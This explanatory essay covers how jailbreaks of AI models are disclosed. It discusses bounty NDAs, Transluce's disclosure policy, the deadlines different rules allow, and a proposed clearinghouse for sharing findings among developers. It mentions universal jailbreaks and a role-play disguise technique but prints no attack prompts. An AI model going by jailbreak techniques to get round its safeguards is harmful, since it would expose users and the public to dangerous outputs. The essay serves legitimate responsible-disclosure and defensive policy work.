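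Complaints about NDAs are older than the current programmes. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, TechTarget reported that NDAs had long frustrated security researchers, who lose credit for their work while companies fix flaws without telling anyone. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when the organisation might not pay them.

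It is unclear how many people refuse to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote commenters on the forum Hacker News, one of whom was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many capable researchers stay away. OpenAI and Anthropic could measure this by asking people who decline an invitation why they declined.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also benefit if companies had to pay more for outside findings, take them more seriously or let researchers publicise them. Barton-Cooper finds universal jailbreaks and has reported them to companies. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers including OpenAI and for public bodies including the EU AI Office. This interest is a reason to be careful with their account of companies' motives, but the NDA terms they quote match those on the companies' own pages.

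### Researchers who stay outside

A researcher who rejects the official terms still has a working jailbreak. She can sell it, publish it or keep it to herself.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market if legitimate channels don't pay enough. OpenAI's $50,000 reward makes this less tempting, but only for people OpenAI accepts and only for the subject the reward covers, so someone with a universal jailbreak for fraud can't claim it.

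Others publish to get attention, to retaliate or to force a quick repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the case of an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and present it as a warning to companies that threaten researchers or break promises to them. Publishing may well speed up the repair, because the company's customers can see the problem, but everyone is exposed until then.

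Keeping a jailbreak secret is safer in the short term because criminals can't copy it. In July 2026, for example, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal technique and withheld it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking such a claim, and a provider that doesn't receive the details can't use them to repair its model, so the weakness remains for others to find.

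Academics face the same choice when they write a paper, and Longpre and Appel report that many tell only one developer or nobody. When FAR.AI ranked four models, it compromised by publishing how many combinations had worked on each model but withholding the details of the successful ones, so customers could compare providers without learning how to repeat the attacks.

### How Transluce decides

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explains how it makes these choices in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026. The policy divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

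A finding counts as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could soon use it to cause concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Most are ordinary software flaws, but Transluce also includes the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and failures involving cyberattacks or biology.

For these, Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is already public, Transluce will normally publish within 60 days of that notice. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. When it thinks the flaw could affect other systems, it may also tell their developers and the companies that host those systems.

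Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing a behavioural flaw, such as a model's tendency to flatter users, its handling of mental health, or most problems with hate speech or extremism. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make the fix in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

Suppose Transluce discovers that a chatbot encourages users' delusions. An attacker gains little from knowing this, and the company may need months of research to change it. But parents could use the information immediately to choose another product, so Transluce would have a good reason to publish at once. If it discovers a prompt that gets the same chatbot to help with a biological weapon, early publication would mostly help attackers, so Transluce should tell the developer first.

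The hardest cases fall between these examples. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a vulnerability requires a specific fix, which some jailbreaks don't have. For those, waiting 60 days achieves little unless the company can at least block the known versions. The policy partly addresses this by letting Transluce withhold details that would do more harm than good, especially for open-weight models.

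Developers can also lose the right to advance notice. Transluce may publish without warning a company that doesn't offer researchers a safe harbor or that has repeatedly retaliated against them. This gives companies a reason to treat testers fairly, but users would also be harmed if attackers exploited the flaw before the company fixed it.

A nondisclosure agreement can override much of this. Transluce sometimes signs one to get deeper access to a system, and then promises only to follow the spirit of its own policy within the agreement's terms. Even an evaluator with a published deadline may therefore have to wait longer to disclose its most interesting findings.

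The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires independent evaluators who follow it to publish a disclosure policy. Readers can then check whether an evaluator did what it promised.

### How long is long enough?

Most disclosure rules include a deadline, even if the parties can extend it. For example, when Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish details after 30 or 45 days, though releasing a patch can change the date.

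| Rule or practice | What it covers | Usual wait before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reports to others | Software flaws | 30 days if critical or high severity, otherwise 45 |
| EU code of practice | Findings of the outside evaluators it protects | No more than 30 business days |
| Transluce's policy | Security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks | No more than 60 days |
| Common practice in software | Software flaws | Often 90 days |
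| Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties | Universal jailbreaks | No deadline |

Anthropic thus gives other organisations weeks of secrecy, while its biology bounty allows it to keep an outsider's finding secret forever. The comparison is a little unfair, because software flaws are easier to repair and the details of a biological jailbreak can be more dangerous. These differences justify waiting longer to publish the details, but they don't justify keeping everything secret permanently.

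Secrecy also becomes less useful over time if the flaw remains, because other people may find it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker independently discovers an unrepaired jailbreak. The chance that one has done so after *n* months is

1 − 0.95^*n*

or 14% after three months, 46% after a year and 71% after two years. The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure varies enormously. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 were so cheap to find in FAR.AI's tests that hiding any one of them would have protected very little. A secret about Fable 5 would probably last longer.

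Several people can find weaknesses in a strong model at about the same time. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* reports that 0DIN already had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 when Amazon's became news. 0DIN was advertising its own bounty programme, and the number doesn't show how serious those jailbreaks were. Still, a company shouldn't assume that the person who reported a flaw is the only one who knows about it.

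A sensible rule would set a separate deadline for each kind of information. The company and other affected developers would get the full details immediately. After 60 days, the researcher could publish the severity, the affected products and whether the company had repaired them. The exact prompt could stay secret for longer if it still worked somewhere, and dangerous answers could stay secret permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar, with NDAs that protect full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay.

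### The proposed clearinghouse

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' models shouldn't have to negotiate a separate agreement with each company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to handle the whole process. For the role-play disguise described earlier, the process would have four steps.

First, the researcher proves her identity to the clearinghouse, agrees to limited confidentiality terms and submits one report. The clearinghouse takes reports all year from ordinary users and specialists.

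Second, its staff grade the jailbreak on a scale that all the leading developers helped write. Outside specialists check whether the malware would work.

Third, the clearinghouse tells all three companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It sets an embargo that leaves reasonable time for repairs. It also helps the companies share what they learn, and could, for example, securely store a collection of disguised prompts that each company uses to train its classifiers.

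Fourth, when the embargo ends, it helps her publish and pays her from a fund that the participating companies contribute to. It also publishes statistics on how often each model fails, how serious the failures are and how long repairs take.

This would let the researcher both get paid and publish, inform companies of flaws they might have missed, and prevent any single company from suppressing the report. It would also give jailbreaks a public record, which they currently lack. Software flaws get numbers in a shared catalogue called CVE, but OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from the flaws it numbers there. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* argues that, without a formal process of this kind, disputes over jailbreaks will probably continue to take place in public.

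The plan also carries risks, because every organisation that receives a report could leak it. If each had a 2% chance of doing so, telling ten of them would create an 18% chance of at least one leak. The clearinghouse would also hold a collection of jailbreaks that had not yet been fixed, a risk that FLARE-AI avoids by not keeping copies by default. The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by sending the full prompt only to developers whose models it had tested and found vulnerable, and a short warning to everyone else.

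Funding could also affect its independence. If the companies pay for the bounties, they could threaten to leave when the statistics embarrass them. Government funding or fixed contributions over several years would weaken that threat.

The clearinghouse couldn't force anyone to repair a model, and a company that ignores emails today could ignore the clearinghouse too. But the company's name would appear in the statistics next to competitors that had fixed the same problem in two weeks, which would give a regulator or a large customer something specific to ask about.

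### Sharing between providers

Providers can warn each other without a new institution, because the Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it to exchange data on jailbreaks and the best ways to block them, much as carmakers share data on self-driving car crashes.

The agreement could fix one of the worst effects of the NDAs. If a researcher in Anthropic's bounty program finds a technique that also works on OpenAI's models, Anthropic's terms allow the company to tell OpenAI, so the researcher wouldn't have to break an NDA. But Anthropic decides whether to share the finding, and a company may hesitate to tell a competitor about a failure in its own product.

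Sharing among Forum members also gives no warning to outside developers or to a bank that uses a member's model. Governments learn only what companies choose or are required to tell them.

In May 2026 Anthropic began to let the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing share their findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. The partners themselves had originally asked for confidentiality. Their findings concern flaws in ordinary software, so the change doesn't affect the biology bounty, but it shows that a company can relax confidentiality rules as a programme matures.

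Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Publishing the number of jailbreaks members shared each year and the typical time taken to fix them would give attackers almost nothing useful.
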